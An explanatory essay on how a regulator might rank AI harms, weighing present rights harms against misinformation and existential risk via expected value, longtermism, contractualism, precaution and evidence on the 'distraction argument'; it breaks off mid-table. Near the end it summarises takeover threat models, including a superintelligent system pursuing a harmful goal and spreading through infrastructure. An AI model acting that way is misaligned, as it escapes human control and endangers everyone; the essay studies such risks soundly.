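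The answers may also be out of date, because all three rounds took place before the rapid progress of 2026. The panel saw a summary of comments in which one expert predicted that by 2030 leading models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own. METR measured 27 hours in 2026, already about two-thirds of the lower figure.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask which remedies work or what they cost, which is the most important omission for a regulator with a limited budget. Suppose the regulator could end most of the harm in file B with one order requiring a hearing before any payment stops, while six months of work on file C would only slightly reduce the chance of a disaster. This would not change the severity scores, but it would make the case for starting with file B much stronger.

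## Choosing a rule for which harms come first

After scoring its three files, a regulator still needs a priority rule, a principle for deciding which harms to address first when resources are limited. Two officials could agree on every severity score and still choose different files if, for example, one counts harm to people not yet born and the other thinks that no total of harm elsewhere justifies leaving a claimant without a hearing.

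### Expected value and future people

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 50 people is worth five lives. The rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which may well mean dealing with an ordinary harm. It favours reducing long-run risk only if future people count as much as people alive today, because there could be an enormous number of them.

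In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad quotes Bostrom's estimate that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10^16 lives, even if people never settle space. On that estimate, lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would be worth at least 100 million lives. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes a rule of thumb that Bostrom also proposed, called "maxipok". Under this rule, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, also wants the world to make reducing that risk a priority.

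Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, give a more detailed argument. They defend what they call strong longtermism, which holds that what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the far future. As a yardstick they use nets that protect people from malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They then estimate how many lives $100 would save, on average, by making a catastrophe less likely:

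| What the $100 pays for | If 10^14 future people are expected | If 10^18 | If 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Reducing the risk from advanced AI | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The lowest population estimate is 10^14 (100 trillion) people. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gives one way to reach this figure, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts for the billion years Earth stays habitable, with ten billion lives per century.

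With that estimate, malaria nets save more lives per $100 than work on asteroids, and slightly more than work on pandemics. Only work on AI saves more than the nets in every column, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for this. If both figures were 0.001%, $100 spent on AI would save only 0.001 lives, fewer than the nets would. They call that combination of figures unreasonable, but it would be hard to disprove.

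### A certain rescue or a small cut in extinction risk

Suppose a government can pay for only one of two projects. The hospital project repairs faulty medical software and certainly saves 10,000 lives. The testing project examines advanced AI models and lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million. In expected lives, they compare like this:

| Who counts | Hospital project | Testing project |
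|---|---|---|
| The 8.2 billion people alive today | 10,000 | 8,200 |
| 10^14 future people as well | 10,000 | 100 million |

The hospital project wins narrowly if only living people count, and loses by a factor of 10,000 if all future people count too. The testing project is ahead once the total passes ten billion people, which takes only another 1.8 billion births, or about 14 years' worth. Counting people in the far future makes the testing project's lead so large that, with 10^14 future people, the project would still tie if it lowered the risk by only one in ten billion.

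However, the testing project has a 999,999 in a million chance of making no difference to humanity's survival, and choosing it means that 10,000 patients die who could have lived. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to give up a great deal for a tiny chance of something enormous. Greaves and MacAskill consider the objection to fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. In their own example, you can save 1,000 people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but it seems at least permissible to save the thousand.

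They reply that refusing such gambles leads to other problems. It seems sensible to trade a guaranteed benefit for a far larger one that is very slightly less likely, and then to make the same kind of trade again. After enough trades, you have only a tiny chance of a gigantic benefit. To avoid this, you must at some point refuse a very slight drop in probability, no matter how much larger the benefit becomes.

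Greaves and MacAskill also point out that a one in a million chance isn't negligible in everyday life. Cycling 35 miles carries about that risk of death, and wearing a helmet isn't considered fanatical. The comparison is fair but slightly favors their argument, because a helmet protects a cyclist on every ride, and those risks add up. The comparison also fits governments better than individual donors. If $1 billion lowers a risk by one in 100,000, a $10,000 donation lowers it by one in ten billion.

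The result also depends on giving a life in 500 years the same weight as a life today. If each life instead counted 1% less for every year until it began, the whole future would count for only about ten billion lives, even if ten billion people were born every century forever. The testing project would then be worth about 18,000 lives instead of 100 million. Most moral philosophers reject such a discount, because a person's date of birth seems no better a reason to neglect her than her place of birth. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists cited by Greaves and MacAskill, 38% agreed that the discount rate should be zero.

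### What happens if the risk stays high

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad raises a different objection, that people who think extinction is likely should expect a short future and so have less to gain by protecting it. This objection doesn't require anyone to discount future lives or distrust expected value.

He starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. To obtain the value of a century, humanity has to survive it and every century before it. The future is therefore worth

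v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 0.2, or 20%, this comes to 4v, or four centuries' worth of value. If r is 0.1%, it comes to 999v.

Removing a fraction f of this century's risk, while leaving later risks unchanged, adds only f·v. With r = 0.2, removing all of this century's risk raises the total from 4v to 5v, because humanity is then sure of this century, worth v, and afterwards faces the same future as before, worth 4v. Halving this century's risk adds v/2, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

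This changes the comparison between the two projects. Suppose a century's value is ten billion lives. Lowering a 20% risk by one in a million removes five millionths of that risk, which is worth 50,000 lives. The testing project is still worth more than the hospital project, but five times as much instead of 10,000 times. If it lowered the risk by only one in ten million, it would be worth less than the hospital project.

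Some assumptions are also inconsistent under the model. If ten billion people live in each century, an expected 10^14 future people requires a constant extinction risk of about one in 10,000 per century. A campaigner therefore can't consistently count 10^14 future lives while warning of a permanent 20% risk per century.

More optimistic versions of the model raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. In the simple model, cutting a 20% risk in this century by a tenth is worth 0.1v. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, the same cut is worth 0.5v. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century at once is worth only about 0.56v. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes a related argument with an economic model in which the chance of extinction, like a person's own mortality, is a reason to discount the future.

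Longtermists reject the assumption that the risk stays high for ever. Many of them think we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when people have dangerous technologies but haven't yet learned to manage them. If humanity gets through it, the risk will fall. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the enormous value of preventing extinction, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. His figures for removing a tenth of this century's risk assume that the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes:

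| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

He compares the short period to facing a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, which would justify spending almost anything on safety. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time she has left.

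Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall. Even if people become wiser, moderate improvements in foresight and cooperation are unlikely to reduce it a hundredfold. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but a pathogen or a hostile AI system could also reach Mars. He leaves aside an important argument, that advanced AI might end the danger by placing civilisation under a single authority able to prevent catastrophes. Such an authority might be hard to distinguish from the lasting tyranny that others fear.

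The best reply is that longtermists don't need to be confident that the risk will fall. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that one must think there is essentially no chance of bringing the risk close to zero to cancel out the value of a very long future. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk drops to 0.01% per century after this one, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. The testing project is then worth about a million lives instead of 50,000. This reply is persuasive, but it makes the ranking depend on that 1% chance, which nobody knows how to measure.

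Accepting longtermism also doesn't settle how much to spend on the long-term future. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, say the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure their conclusion would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

### Rights as limits on trade-offs

Some philosophers deny that a government may simply add up benefits and choose the largest total. Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps", which normally override policies that would make society as a whole better off. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated them as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. On either view, the welfare agency in file B can't justify denying claimants a hearing because doing so saves money.

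This favours rights-based harm, but less than people often assume. Nozick's constraints forbid the regulator to violate rights but don't require it to prevent as many violations by others as it can, so a regulator that begins with file C has not broken them. It may still have a special reason to begin with file B, because the welfare agency is part of the same state, and a state that wrongs people owes them a remedy. A private charity choosing between the files would not have that obligation.

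One objection is that it would be absurd to respect every right if doing so led to extinction. Dworkin accepted that a government could override a right to prevent a catastrophe, and Nozick left the question open. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we ought to choose an option close to the best one when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is fairly small and no serious constraint forbids that option. Choosing which cause to fund usually meets these conditions, because giving money to one cause doesn't violate the rights of people helped by another. They don't think their argument would justify atrocities, partly because a government can almost always achieve a similar long-term benefit without committing one. A government could therefore give weight to future people when setting its budget and still refuse to imprison anyone without trial for their sake.

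A deeper disagreement is about whether many small claims can outweigh one large claim. Contractualists think an action is right if we can justify it to each person it affects, considered one at a time. In the comparison above, each patient could complain that she will die without the hospital project. Everyone else could complain only of losing a one-in-a-million improvement in their chances, and their number wouldn't matter. Even if nobody knew which 10,000 of two million people would die, each of the two million would gain 5,000 times as much from the hospital project as from the testing project.

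Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that longtermism conflicts with plausible doubts about adding up people's claims, and in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that it is largely incompatible with contractualism. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* adds that any particular future person is extremely unlikely to exist, which further weakens that person's claim. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets to people who already exist.

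Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would excuse too much. One person who cuts her carbon emissions barely helps any other individual, yet many people think she ought to do it. Climate policies also change who is born, because they alter where people live and whom they meet. If we owed nothing to people whose existence depends on our choices, governments would have little duty to prevent climate damage in later centuries. This is a serious problem for contractualists. But abandoning the hospital patients is so hard because it means leaving many identifiable people to die, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of their examples involves that.

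A person who thinks that never being born harms nobody can still worry about some long-run risks. If a dictator used AI to rule forever, people would exist either way, but they would live worse lives under the dictator.

### Present harm to disadvantaged people

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her "Gender Shades" study of bias in commercial facial analysis, thinks harms already happening should come first. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an excerpt from her book reprinted by AIPressRoom, she describes people as "excoded" when, for example, a hospital's triage program leaves them without care or a screening program denies them a home. She borrows "structural violence" from the sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for institutions that prevent people from meeting their basic needs. She warns that if we rank sudden violent death as the ultimate harm,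 we may overlook systems that "kill us slowly".

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna also call for attention to what companies are doing with AI today. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the pursuit of general-purpose AI already harms marginalised groups, and urged researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks that engineers can test properly.

This rule combines three reasons for putting a harm first: it is certain, it is happening now, and its victims were already badly off. These reasons don't always apply together. A trading program that loses a billionaire half his fortune does certain, present harm, but he is still rich. A pandemic started with a model's help is uncertain, but it would probably be worst for people without good hospitals.

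Disadvantage is probably the best of the three reasons. Losing €500 a month may leave a claimant hungry, while a surgeon might only have to cancel a holiday. But giving extra weight to the worse-off will reverse only fairly close rankings. If each hospital patient counted double because she was poor, the hospital project would be worth 20,000 lives, which is further above 8,200 but still far below 100 million.

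The argument from certainty risks counting probability twice, because expected value already includes it. Its defenders can reply that they dislike *unknown* probabilities. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Someone might likewise prefer malaria nets to AI safety research because the nets' benefits are much better measured. Some philosophers defend preferring known probabilities, but Greaves and MacAskill think it is irrational. They add that an altruist should care about how uncertain the world's future is, not how uncertain her own contribution is. Humanity's chances are already very unclear, and preparing for a pandemic doesn't obviously make them more so.

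A critic might also say that the rule neglects disadvantaged people who would die in a catastrophe. But Buolamwini supports a ban on autonomous weapons, and suggests that companies that fear their products could end humanity should not release them. This is a reasonable answer for measures that take few of the regulator's resources, but it leaves open what the regulator should do when preventing a catastrophe would take half its staff.

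People also disagree about what the worst case is. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) argue in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* that such judgements depend on culture. They offer a less dramatic worst case, in which rich countries and companies write the rules for AI and poorer countries have to accept them. If the regulator asks only engineers from rich countries what they fear most, it may never hear about this possibility.

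### Public knowledge first

The case for starting with public knowledge is that people need it to solve every other problem. Researchers who study epistemic security worry that a society that can't agree on basic facts will respond badly to an emergency such as a pandemic. Voters who don't believe reports of wrongful benefit decisions won't demand reform, and governments that can't tell good evidence from bad won't regulate dangerous models sensibly.

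80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* uses nearly the same argument to conclude instead that survival should be our first priority, because we can still solve our other problems as long as civilisation exists. The two categories can't both come first. A hospital needs electricity for every operation, but it doesn't follow that it should spend its next million euros on generators. If the power supply already works, hiring another surgeon would save more lives.

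Defenders can answer that a small improvement in public knowledge helps with many problems at once. Making a society 1% better at handling 100 equally serious problems does as much good as completely solving one of them. This argument works for something like a trusted national statistics office, which helps people with many decisions. It works less well for file A, because correcting the deadline a chatbot gives for postal votes protects those votes but won't help stop a pandemic. The regulator should therefore ask which other problems a correction would help to solve, and by how much.

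### Precaution

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) defends the safety engineering rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Its main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after a cold night stiffened the seals in its rocket boosters. Engineers had warned against launching, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100.

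Price suggests that a technology that might threaten everyone should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38%, is about 38,000 times higher. Price acknowledges that the comparison is rough, because one figure covers a single flight and the other covers a whole technology over many decades. But it explains why he objects to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. He argues that anyone who wants to set aside a possible catastrophe should carry the heavier burden of proof.

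The usual objection is that somebody could block anything by inventing a terrible enough danger. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet. Price replies that we should listen to relevant experts, and that many of them give probabilities for an AI disaster that are far from tiny. That answers the charge that AI risk is invented, but the regulator still has to decide how much safety to require. Delay can also be dangerous. If the model in file C could help design a vaccine, withholding it might lead to more deaths in the next pandemic.

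A precautionary rule mostly puts long-run risks first, but it can also protect rights. Price points out that criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. By the same reasoning, the agency in file B should need good evidence before it stops a claimant's income. His rule is better for deciding which dangers deserve attention than for ranking them, since files B and C could both satisfy it.

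### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Many philanthropists compare problems by importance (how much good it would do to solve them), tractability (how much progress extra work would make) and neglectedness (how little work others are doing). One version multiplies three quantities to estimate the good done by one more unit of work:

good done per 1% of the problem solved × percentage solved per 1% increase in resources × percentage by which one more unit increases resources

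Here is an invented example, in which the unit is one month of a staff member's time:

| | File B | File C |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving 1% of the problem | 1 point | 50 points |
| Share solved by 1% more resources | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Months of work already going into it | 10 | 1,000 |
| Increase from one more month | 10% | 0.1% |
| Value of one more month | 5 points | 1 point |

File C is the far more important problem, but the regulator should start with file B because a month of work there achieves more. If others were putting only 100 months into file C, one more month would be worth 10 points and file C would come first. The method can put any category of harm first, although longtermists often use it to argue for work on existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill cite how few organisations funded AI safety in 2020 as a sign that it was neglected. The regulator would need current figures,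 because a cause stops being neglected once enough people work on it.

A problem can also be neglected because nothing works against it, and a single inspector may achieve nothing without a full team. Defenders can reply that a good estimate of tractability will account for both facts. A more fundamental limitation is that a longtermist and a contractualist will enter very different numbers in the first row of the table, so the method organises their disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

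### Which disagreements are about facts?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series, said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and paired optimists with pessimists. They then looked for "root" disagreements, which don't depend on another disagreement. In the debate about existential risk, 7,526 of 9,182 pairs of arguments reached conflicting conclusions. These were the main sources of disagreement in the three debates they studied:

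| Source of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| What is true now | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| What is good or bad | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The 33% counts all disagreements, while the other figures count only root ones. Disagreements over definitions make up most of the rest.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. By contrast, the neuroscientist and podcast host Andrew Huberman questioned whether comfort from an artificial companion is as good as comfort from a person, without disputing evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness. More evidence could bring LeCun and Yampolskiy closer to agreement, but it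 might not help resolve the argument about companions.

The study by Koçak and colleagues does not show that disputes about priorities are mostly factual, because it compared people who disagree about how dangerous something is. Someone who puts benefit claimants ahead of future generations may accept every forecast of extinction and still think that we owe more to the living. The podcast's guests also talk mainly about science and technology, and speakers left 42% of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them. An earlier project in which opposing experts talked for months supports the result for existential risk, since it also found that they differed mainly over forecasts and causes.

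A simple test helps with priorities: give both sides the same figures and see whether they still disagree. In the comparison of the two projects, a longtermist and a contractualist can both accept the one in a million and the 10^14 and still choose differently, so their disagreement is about values. Applied to the other disputes, the test gives these results:

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What might help to settle it |
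|---|---|---|
| How much would testing a model lower the risk? | Fact | Trials of the tests on models with known faults |
| Will the risk of extinction fall after this century? | Fact, but a distant forecast | Little, for now |
| Would better public knowledge help solve other problems? | Fact | Comparing how well-informed and badly informed places handle similar crises |
| Do people who may never exist have a claim on us? | Value | Argument about cases, such as climate policy |
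| Should harm to disadvantaged people count for more? | Value | Argument, and a vote if it fails |
| Should we act on tiny probabilities? | Rational choice | Better theories of decision-making |

### Signs of a badly argued ranking

Some errors are arithmetical, such as multiplying a small reduction in risk by the entire future, as if nothing else could end it. A *Summary* of Thorstad's work gives two versions of this mistake. One is to treat a lower risk this century as a lower risk in every century to come. To raise humanity's chance of surviving until Earth becomes less habitable by even one in 100 million, the risk in each century would have to be around one in a million or less. The other is to ignore background risk. Preventing a pandemic doesn't secure the next billion years if a war is likely to kill everyone in the following century.

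A ranking is also suspect when it compares the size of one problem with the results of work on another. The argument "AI could kill everyone, so testing this model comes first" leaves out how much the test would reduce the danger. People make the same mistake about present harms when they cite millions of benefit claimants in support of a measure that would help 50.

A writer may also apply different standards of evidence to different categories of harm, demanding proof that AI could cause extinction while accepting a guess about how many votes a chatbot changed, or the reverse. Some writers attack motives instead of assessing the evidence. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticises called warnings about extinction a magician's "sleight of hand". Even if some companies benefit from such warnings, that doesn't show whether the warnings are true.

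A project that ranks first under every rule should also raise suspicion. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that the best way to save lives now is also the best way to improve the far future, since few things are best for two such different purposes. An honest ranking usually means that some harm has to wait, and its author should be able to name that harm and the figure that would change the order.

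## Checking whether the categories compete or feed one another

Sceptics of existential risk often make the "distraction argument" that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from the harms AI is already doing. Other researchers claim instead that present harms can help cause a long-run catastrophe, so reducing them also protects the future. Both claims are causal, so evidence can count for or against them.

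### The distraction argument

In May 2023 more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives and others, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Timnit Gebru soon called the idea a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to concentrate on known problems such as biased outputs and loss of privacy. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, also said that current problems deserved full attention, which complicates the argument that talk of extinction mainly serves technology companies.

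Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. Its premises are that such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

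Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first effect. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of problem. Both points are fair, but one of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

Concern about long-term risks distracts from present harms only if it takes something those harms would otherwise have received. For that to happen, both must draw on the same limited supply. Inspectors' time is limited in this way, because an afternoon spent on one case can't be spent on another, but a person can worry about two things at once. The distraction argument therefore needs separate tests for public concern, news coverage, research and money.

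### Public concern

The best test of public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about either existential risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

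The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The changes were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | Not asked | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
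| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-values show how easily chance alone could produce such a difference. They are adjusted for the number of tests because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if headlines had no effect on anything, about three of 69 unadjusted tests would pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

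Only the drop of 0.42 in Study 2 looks like distraction. It narrowly misses the threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), but that doesn't prove there was no effect. In Study 3, which used the same question with more people, concern rose slightly. Judging by the unadjusted p-value, that result is still compatible with a drop of up to about 0.2 points. The experiments therefore make a large loss of concern unlikely, but they can't exclude a slight one.

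They also don't settle what legislators or funders do. Someone can rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. Legislators also hear from lobbyists and advisers for months, which may affect them more than reading five headlines once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the finding is evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but leaves open whether funding and regulators' attention are diverted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

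Extinction may not interest the public enough to distract it from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The team, which works mostly for advocacy groups that want stronger protection against AI risks, including extinction, recommends campaigning on everyday harms to create demand for regulation. If campaigners follow this advice, worry about extinction will lead to more publicity for present harms.

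### News coverage and official agendas

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the harms and risks in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories:

| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, including lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
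| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as overreliance | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13% of articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. The ranking is probably right, but the figures are rough. GPT-4o labelled the articles, and when Allaham and colleagues checked 1,060 of its labels, about 15% were plainly wrong. They also had to leave out most articles behind paywalls.

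The choice of categories can also affect how common a harm appears. The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used the AI Risk Repository's domains to classify news coverage from six countries. The most common domain combines environmental harm with inequality and lost jobs, so a reader who saw only its name might overestimate how often newspapers write about the environment.

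Neither count shows what newspapers would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction. A fall in the share of articles about rights would not prove distraction either. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles on AI one year, 300 of them about people's rights. The next year it publishes 3,000, of which 750 are about rights and 300 about extinction. The share about rights has fallen from 30% to 25%, but readers get two and a half times as many of those articles.

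Official agendas are sometimes less flexible. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other processes were better suited to those problems. Days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. An order can add subjects more easily because it doesn't have to fit them into a fixed number of sessions. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also narrowed its agenda by dropping bias and privacy.

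In American states, AI's benefits may draw more attention away from each category of harm than the other categories do. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. The reports consistently emphasized benefits more than risks, and their discussions of risk tended to be brief and vague.

### Research

Most researchers on these problems work in either AI ethics or AI safety. AI ethics covers fairness, accountability and the present effects of AI on society. AI safety covers how to keep AI systems reliable and under control, often with a focus on catastrophic risks.

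Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify each paper as safety, ethics or mixed, then looked at who had co-written papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been roughly 50%.

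The 83.1% figure seems to exclude people who work in both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own field. Suppose there are 100 collaborations within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between the two. Safety's figure is then 100 out of 136, ethics' is 77 out of 113, and the overall figure is 177 out of 213, or 83.1%. The three published figures fit together this way only if collaborations involving people who work in both fields are excluded, yet those people made up 51% of the authors in the network. The division is real, but saying that four in five of all collaborations stay within one field overstates it.

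Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connections are fragile, because 88% of the shortest routes between the fields pass through just 5% of authors. But when they assigned the field labels at random, the figure was still 86%. Most of this concentration therefore has little to do with ethics and safety, and probably arises because a few scientists have very many co-authors.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers on how far each one discussed the other field's positions and combined the two fields' concerns. The model placed 95.4% of the papers in a category called "disengagement". Of the other 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field.

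The disengagement scores can't show that people in one field refuse to talk to those in the other. A paper on making an image classifier more reliable may have no reason to discuss the other field's priorities. Many of the disengaged papers mention the other field in passing, and overall 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field. The scores are also uncertain, because the researchers' own judgements at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement rose after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their answers.

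None of this shows that safety research displaces ethics research. The 6,442 papers came from a pool of 102,329, so about 94% of the papers at those conferences were on neither subject. Either field could double without taking papers from the other. But because the fields are separate, problems that fall between them get little attention. Only six of the 163 papers were about whether AI systems that are safe individually are also safe together.

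### Money

The evidence on funding is the thinnest. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the statement on extinction, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Gebru's research institute received a larger annual grant from the foundation that month. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, but did not say over how many years.

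These grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible. They don't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had talked about extinction, and a few grants from 2023 are a poor guide to funding in 2026. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the influence of funding an open question.

Whether money moves from one cause to the other depends on who is giving it. A donor who cares only about extinction wouldn't have paid for a study of welfare algorithms. Displacement is more likely where one organisation pays for both, such as a government research agency or a company's safety team. The regulator with three files is in that position. If it moves six inspectors from the benefit-fraud score to the unreleased model, claimants have six fewer inspectors working on their case, whatever surveys show about public concern. The regulator can measure this displacement by recording how many months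 its staff spend on each file and which cases they put off.

### How present harms could lead to a catastrophe

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that existing AI could make a catastrophe more likely without causing one directly. Toby Ord's term for this is an "existential risk factor". A war between great powers is the usual example, since it might not end humanity but could lead countries to build and use worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI could have a similar effect by shifting power between states, companies and citizens, and by damaging the information people rely on.

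Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, develops this idea by separating two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a single superintelligent system pursues a harmful goal, spreads through the networks that run the economy and infrastructure, and grows stronger faster than anyone can respond. On the accumulative route, no single system is that dangerous:

1. Many AI systems cause limited damage in different places, for example to news, markets or privacy.
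2. The damage spreads to whatever depends on them.
3. Problems in one area make those in another worse.
4. Society becomes less able to recover from each new problem.
5. A shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it never recovers.

Like gradual disempowerment, this could happen without an AI system that seeks power. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

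Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, identifies three claims that such a story needs. AI must cause several distinct harms, their interaction must make the total much worse than the sum of the parts, and the total must be large enough to be a catastrophe. To illustrate the second claim, suppose a blackout and widespread false rumours would each do 10 units of damage alone. If they happen together, people may ignore true warnings about unsafe water, and the damage may be 50 units instead of 20. Bales argues only that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate.

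### Which links have evidence?

Parts of Kasirzadeh's scenario can be combined into one chain that runs through all three categories of harm. Fakes and propaganda leave people unable to agree on basic facts. The government responds to the unrest with more surveillance. People who feel watched stop criticising it. With no effective opposition, nobody can remove it. Finally, a crisis gives it the powers to make its rule permanent. The evidence for these links varies a lot:

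| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Fakes destroy agreement on facts | Weak; Bales notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections |
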